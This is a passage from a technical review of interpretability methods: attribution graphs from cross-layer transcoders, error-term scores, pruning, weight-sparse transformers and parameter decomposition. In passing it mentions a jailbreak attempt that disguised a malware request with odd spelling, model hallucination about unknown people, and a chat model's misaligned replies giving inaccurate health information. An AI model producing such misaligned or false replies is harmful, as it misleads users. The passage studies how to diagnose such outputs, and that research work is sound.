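Latents also affect other latents, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) maps these chains of effects for a single prompt. It replaces the network's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

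When the researchers ran an 18-layer language model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, it predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. For a particular prompt, they therefore make two adjustments. They add an *error term* at each layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The effects between latents are also linear up to each latent's threshold, so the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

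$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect per unit. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input, without the first-order approximation that latent attribution needs. The resulting *attribution graph* runs from the tokens of the prompt through the latents to the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, the Texas latents weakened, and when they replaced the Texas latents with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They stress that a graph is a hypothesis about the original model until such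 an intervention supports it. They report that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Error terms have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so any path traced back to one ends there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two measures of how much error terms matter. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only along paths free of error terms. The replacement score is stricter. If every node received 90% of its input from latents, error-free paths would carry 90% of the influence after one step, 73% after three and 59% after five.

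| Source | Model or method | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | One graph, cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same prompt, one transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Average of 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.95 on GPT-2 and about 0.8 on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The sources use different models and prompts, so their results don't support a ranking of methods.

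Both scores describe the adjusted model. To find out whether the original works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in it and compared the effects on later latents with the influence in the graph, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not help, and they made the sizes of the effects less accurate. So short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. The influence calculation replaces negative edges with positive ones or zero, so a high influence does not show whether a latent promoted the output or suppressed it.

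Error terms are a particular problem for anomalous outputs because the transcoder is least accurate on unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Fixed attention patterns leave another gap. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a token after the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step took place in the attention patterns.

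*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that graphs built from the model's own neurons need no error terms if they include every neuron. With only 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders had better replacement scores than neurons, but another family did not. The paper also traced expressions of distress in the language model Gemma 3 27B to individual neurons. Another language model then kept only the candidates with an evident connection to distress or apology. That step makes the explanation more plausible, but it could discard a neuron that mattered for a less obvious reason.

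### Causes that the scores can hide

Feature splitting spreads a cause over many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Such splitting distorts averages over prompts. Suppose a concept adds 6 to the score on each of twelve prompts, but a different latent represents it each time. Each latent then averages 0.5 and ranks below an unimportant one that adds 1 on every prompt.

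The researchers deal with this by grouping related latents by hand into *supernodes*. In one prompt, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered, so they treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, for example by clustering similar directions, but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. Learned blocks would automate part of the grouping. However, blocks are the same for every prompt, so they can't adapt when the right grouping changes. In a text about electronics, for example, those three latents might play different roles.

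When scores depend on the latents' strengths, absorption moves the score to the wrong latent, so the dog latent, for example, gets the entire score for the animal concept. If the scores instead use projections and a baseline of zero, the animal and dog latents would each get the full score for an output that depends only on the animal direction, because the activation at a dog token still contains that direction. OpenAI's formula would therefore find the animal latent but count the effect twice, and interference from overlapping directions can give a score to latents for concepts that are absent.

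Ablation can miss a cause entirely when components are redundant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this by distinguishing three ways components combine. It uses two kinds of intervention to tell them apart: removing a component from a normal run, and restoring it in a run that lacks the relevant information.

| Two latents combine as | Removing one | Restoring one when both are missing |
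|---|---|---|
| AND (both necessary) | Output lost | No recovery |
| OR (either sufficient) | No change | Full recovery |
| ADDER (effects add up) | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

Removing latents one at a time misses any pair in which either latent alone can produce the output (an OR), because the remaining latent compensates. Restoring them one at a time misses latents that produce the output only together (an AND). The film review "superb, not boring" led to a similar conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradients, like removal, miss redundant latents when two of them have already brought the output to a plateau.

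An anomalous output can also result from a latent that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "I can't answer" responses, and latents for familiar names suppress them. When the model produces a made-up answer about an unfamiliar person, the cause may be that the "can't answer" latents were inactive, and an attribution graph normally shows only active latents. The researchers found these latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a fictitious Michael Batkin and examining latents active in at least one of them. OpenAI's pairs would not reveal an inactive latent in this way, because both replies share the same prompt. The projection formula can in principle score a below-average activation, but it can't identify what kept the activation low.

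### What could cause an output and what did

Steering shows only what a latent can do, which may not be what it did in a particular reply. Suppose the loss on a misaligned reply falls by 5 for each unit of latent P and by 1 for each unit of latent Q. On the prompt in question, P is at its average level and Q is 3 units above its own, so attribution gives P a score of 0 and Q a score of 3. Adding four units of each would lower the loss by about 20 for P and 4 for Q, so steering makes P look like the main cause, although it contributed nothing to the reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw the same distinction between a gradient, which finds latents that could cause a reply, and an attribution, which looks for those that did.

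Subtracting a latent is also inconclusive. Subtracting four units of P from the misaligned model would raise the loss on that reply by about 20, because the latent would end up far below its average. Mean ablation would leave P unchanged and have no effect.

This limits what the 53% and 40% establish. The researchers obtained both figures by adding the provocative latent to a separate, well-behaved model, so they measure what the latent can do in that model. The evidence that it contributed to the original replies is its attribution score, which is an estimate. One could test that estimate by mean-ablating the latent on the original 35 prompts and measuring how far the odds shift from each misaligned reply to its acceptable counterpart. A large shift would support the attribution. If there were no shift, one could then ablate the latent together with the latents most similar to it, in case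 one of them had the same effect.

The interventions used to test attribution graphs are also stronger than ablation. In several experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group of latents instead of removing it, and they chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Both choices make it easier to confirm that the group can affect the output, but harder to tell how much it contributed on the original prompt.

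OpenAI compared its steering effects with the usual range for random latents. A result by Korznikov and colleagues, cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes such comparisons more important. When they constrained SAEs so that the learned directions barely moved from their random starting points, the SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

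## Sparsity in the network's own weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders give a sparse explanation of a dense network, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. Another approach is to make the network itself sparse, so that each unit connects to only a few others and an investigator has fewer paths to trace.

A dense network can contain small circuits. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a dense vision transformer recognised one class of image with near-perfect accuracy using fewer than 10% of its connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Sparse weights offer a stronger guarantee, as the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains. If the units are the model's own neurons and channels,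 a zero weight between two of them rules out a direct connection on every input. However, weight-sparse models are very expensive to train.

### Pruning single weights and whole units

*Pruning* removes weights from a network that has already been through training, usually followed by more training to restore accuracy. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. A method called Wanda also takes the inputs into account and scores the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ by

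$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the size of input $j$ over some sample data. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2 scores 0.2. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first, although it contributes more to the output.

Pruning can also remove a whole neuron or attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens). This is block sparsity applied to weights, with all of a neuron's weights as one group. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with 100 inputs each. Removing 70% of every neuron's weights leaves 100 neurons with 30 inputs each, while removing 70 neurons leaves 30 with 100 inputs each. Both layers keep 3,000 weights, but the second has fewer neurons to score.

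### Attribution maps of pruned networks

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pruning improves attributions to pixels. The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs and removed 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of its weights. At each stage they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network.

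The Gini coefficient measured how concentrated the scores were. It is near 0 when all pixels have equal scores and near 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. The ROAD test measured faithfulness by filling in the highest-scoring pixels and recording how fast accuracy fell.

| Measure | Slope-based maps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of scores | Peaks near 10% pruning | Peaks near 20% pruning |
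| Faithfulness score | Best at 20% pruning | Little change up to 20%, best at 50–70% |

For integrated gradients, the faithfulness score was highest at the pruning levels where the maps looked noisier to the researchers, so plausibility and faithfulness again did not match. The researchers also extracted visual concepts for the class "parachute" and judged them by eye. At 30% pruning and above, images of canopies increasingly shared a concept with unrelated textures and water scenes.

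The faithfulness gains may arise because pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels, rather than because their attributions are better. Their accuracy would then fall faster whichever pixels were removed first. Comparing each network's curve with its own curve for a random pixel ranking would separate the two explanations. Putting an unpruned network through the same resetting and retraining would also show how much of the change is due to pruning.

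### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) also examined the network's internals. The first version, published in March 2026, used Wanda to remove between 10% and 70% of the weights of DeiT-III, a vision transformer, followed by two rounds of training on the full dataset. Accuracy fell from 83.7% before pruning to 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed.

To find a circuit for one class of image, Zhang gave every *node*, such as a neuron or a channel, a mask $m_i$ of 0 or 1. Nodes with a mask of 0 keep their average activation. The search then minimises

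$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(m) + \kappa\sum_i m_i ,$$

the error on the task plus a charge for each active node. The table gives averages over 100 classes. The last column divides the circuit's edges by the share of weights that pruning left.

| Weights removed | Share of nodes in circuit | Share of all edges in circuit | Share of remaining edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
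| 10% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 12.9% | 43.1% |

At 70% pruning, circuits have 2.5 times fewer edges than in the dense model, but only because the whole network has fewer. They use a larger share of the remaining edges and of the nodes. Zhang concludes that pruning spreads the computation over more units.

Wanda makes this outcome likely because it removes the lowest-scoring weights within each unit's row. At 70% pruning, every unit still keeps 30% of its inputs, so none disappears. The share of nodes jumps between the dense model and 10% pruning, probably because the dense model didn't receive the extra training. But the share also rises between 10% and 70% pruning, so the difference in training doesn't explain why circuits failed to shrink.

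Zhang also defines a quality score for circuits, which multiplies the accuracy a circuit retains by the share of nodes it leaves out. Zhang reports that this score rises from 0.60 to 0.78, but those values fit the definition only if the share is calculated for edges instead of nodes. With the reported shares of nodes, the score falls from about 0.63 to 0.52.

The other tests showed no systematic improvement. For the 50 most important neurons per class in three layers, pruning did not consistently change how well a neuron distinguished its class or how many classes it responded to. SAE latents did not become more interpretable. The SAE's explained variance fell from 99.3% to 94.1%, but Zhang had chosen its settings on the dense model. Doubling the number of active latents removed almost half of the error at 70% pruning.

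The attribution maps' insertion score rose slightly with light pruning, to 0.714 at 30%, then fell to 0.663 at 70%. The deletion score improved from about 0.200 to 0.175 over the same range. Both scores are areas under a curve of the model's confidence, so a model that is less confident on altered images gets a worse insertion score and a better deletion score, even if its attributions are equally good. The results therefore give no clear evidence that attributions became more or less faithful.

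### Training with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI to work with few weights from early on, whereas pruning starts from a network that learned to use all its weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

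The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Zhang later adopted this mask-based search. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit from the model severely damaged performance on the task.

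The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 edges in total, so nearly a quarter of those edges belong to this circuit.

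A second circuit gives better evidence of faithfulness because it made it possible to predict a mistake. According to the circuit, the model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this error, and so did similarly capable dense models. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

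*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but reduces its ability. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

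They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. Maps called *bridges* translate activations between the two models at each layer, and the training loss penalises mixtures of dense and sparse layers whose predictions differ from the dense model's. When the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This steering test shows that the dense model has a direction with that effect, but not that the two models use the same circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a pair on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

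### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* is a replication using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, and the circuits looked readable. The paper then applied the same search to a nonsense task, in which the correct word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, the search must have built the circuit from parts with other uses.

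Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head attended back to the name in the sentence in the complete model, but attended equally to every token in the circuit. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit.

The clearest test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged …", where the next word should refer to the first person named. The search used only pairs of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by choosing the sex opposite to that of the second person. The complete model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% when both people had the same sex, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 77 circuits that met the target loss, many followed that rule and gave the correct word almost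 no probability on same-sex pairs.

Part of the explanation is *normalisation*, a step that rescales an activation to a standard size. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct word, for a total of 5 in an activation of length 50. Rescaling the activation to length 1 reduces this component to 0.1. A circuit with only five of those nodes adds 0.5, but if its whole activation has length 5, the rescaled component is also 0.1, so five nodes appear to have the same effect as fifty. Fixing the scale at its original value made circuits much larger. These circuits generalised better to same-sex pairs in one model and worse in another, so fixing the scale doesn't solve the whole problem.

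The author set removed nodes to zero in these circuits because this made them smaller, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results count against judging circuits by size and task loss alone, but the author stresses that they don't show that weight-sparse training is a mistake.

### Masks on the connections between latents

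Connections can also be made sparse between latents, without changing the original network's weights. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* does this with learned masks. If $D_u$ is the decoder of an earlier dictionary and $E_d$ the encoder of a later one, the *virtual weights* $V = E_dD_u$ give the direct effect of each earlier latent on each later one. Many of these weights connect latents that never interact on real text, as the Transformer Circuits Thread points out for weights that pass through the narrow residual stream. A mask $M$ of zeros and ones selects which to keep, and with offsets left out, a later latent's strength becomes

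$$z_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{du}\odot V_{du})\,z_u\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask is the same for all inputs, whereas an attribution graph selects its edges anew for each prompt.

The training loss has four terms. Two are reconstruction errors, one for the dictionaries reading the real activations and one for the sparsely connected version. The third keeps the sparsely connected version close to the one that reads the real activations, because otherwise it could learn to reach the right activations by a different route. The fourth penalises connections.

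The main test used Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. Error fell as the number of connections rose, but it remained high even with all connections present, because each layer passes its errors to the next. Many latents also never activated. One latent, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 incoming connections, mostly from latents for "of" in different contexts. Feature splitting had left no single latent for "of", so the mask could not reduce these connections to one. The author considers the results too ambiguous to support or reject the approach. The approach also takes attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

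Attention can be made sparse separately. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that accounting for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in a model with sparse attention than in ordinary GPT-2. The graph therefore takes less compute and is easier to read, but the counts alone can't establish whether it is right.

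### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* keeps the dense network and divides its weights into parts, of which any one input should need only a few. The method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_cv_c^\top$ is a *subcomponent*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes it as reading one direction of the activation, $v_c$, and writing another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

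A separate network estimates how necessary subcomponent $c$ is for the current token, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The decomposition has to tolerate any weakening of the parts it marks as unnecessary. If each subcomponent has a multiplier $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, and $\Delta$ has one between 0 and 1, the model's output should hardly change. The full objective is

$$\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 ,$$

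with the sum averaged over tokens. The first two terms measure the change in output, first for multipliers chosen to do the most damage and then for random ones. The third favours few necessary subcomponents per token.

The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from combining unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent that is fully necessary on $n$ tokens, the term is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. One subcomponent necessary on 100 tokens has a penalty of about 666, while two that divide those tokens equally have a combined penalty of about 567. Splitting one job between two subcomponents that are both necessary on all 100 tokens would double the penalty.

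Testing combinations matters because the effects of different parts can cancel. Suppose one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a search that only tests removing them together could discard them. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so this method has to mark both as necessary. In a comment on the replication, a developer of parameter decomposition proposes testing pruned circuits the same way.

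*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that an earlier version of parameter decomposition used gradient attribution to choose the necessary parts. The later versions intervene on the parts to test whether they are necessary, which avoids the errors of a gradient estimate.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and 205 were needed for an average token. The main test measures the model's loss under different multipliers and finds the point in its original training when it had the same loss.

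| Subcomponents active | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rises as the other subcomponents are switched off, so they still contribute something together. If they were unnecessary, the last two rows would match the second. In the adversarial test, the output's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, which is zero for identical predictions, reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers call the decomposition somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, though they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

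With its usual objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when all methods had matching objectives, although parameter decomposition was less sensitive to the training objective. Its clearest advantage was that it was less prone to feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available latents.

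Subcomponents can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, several heads attend mainly to recent tokens. Only one of the tested subcomponents that form these heads' queries greatly reduced that attention when removed. Scoring each head separately would have split this function across several scores. The decomposition found this natural group in the weights without an investigator specifying which heads belonged together.

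### When fewer connections could help

The number of connections in a network does not by itself affect attributions to input variables. Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes, so pruning that leaves this function unchanged also leaves the attributions and their scores on tests such as deletion unchanged. A sparse network can also compute functions that are hard to attribute. For example, $1 - e^{-5x}$ needs only one connection, but a slope-based score still fails on it.

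Sparse connections could help if they limit which inputs interact. Take

$$f = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\,x_3 - x_4),$$

a network with two hidden units that read two inputs each. Blanking out $x_3$ and $x_4$ removes exactly the second term, whatever the other inputs are. Scores for the two pairs are therefore exact, and the groups come from the model instead of the investigator.

Depth quickly weakens this advantage. If every unit takes input from ten others, an output can depend on 1,000 inputs after three layers. Pruning 70% of the weights barely limits which inputs an output can depend on. In layers of 768 units where each keeps a random 30% of its inputs, about 69 two-step routes still connect any pair of units two layers apart. This may be one reason why Gao and colleagues found compact circuits with one weight in a thousand nonzero, while Zhang did not with three in ten, though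 the two studies also differ in training, task and type of data.

For attributions to internal components, having fewer connections makes it practical to test each route. Sparsity could also make ablation more reliable if it removes backup routes, because ablating a component shows its full effect when nothing can substitute for it. Magnitude pruning doesn't target backup routes, however, and may keep two redundant routes if both have large weights. Whatever the method, the circuit has to behave like the complete model on inputs not used to find it, and its nodes should have the same activations as in the complete model.

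A sparse model can also be used to test other methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the directions that SAEs and transcoders learn with vectors the model itself uses, which provides a known answer to check against without artificial activations. To use a sparse model to explain an anomalous output from a dense one, however, researchers must show that both models produce the output for the same reason. The chat model that gave inaccurate health information is dense, and pruning it or training a sparse substitute would create another model whose misaligned replies might have a different cause.
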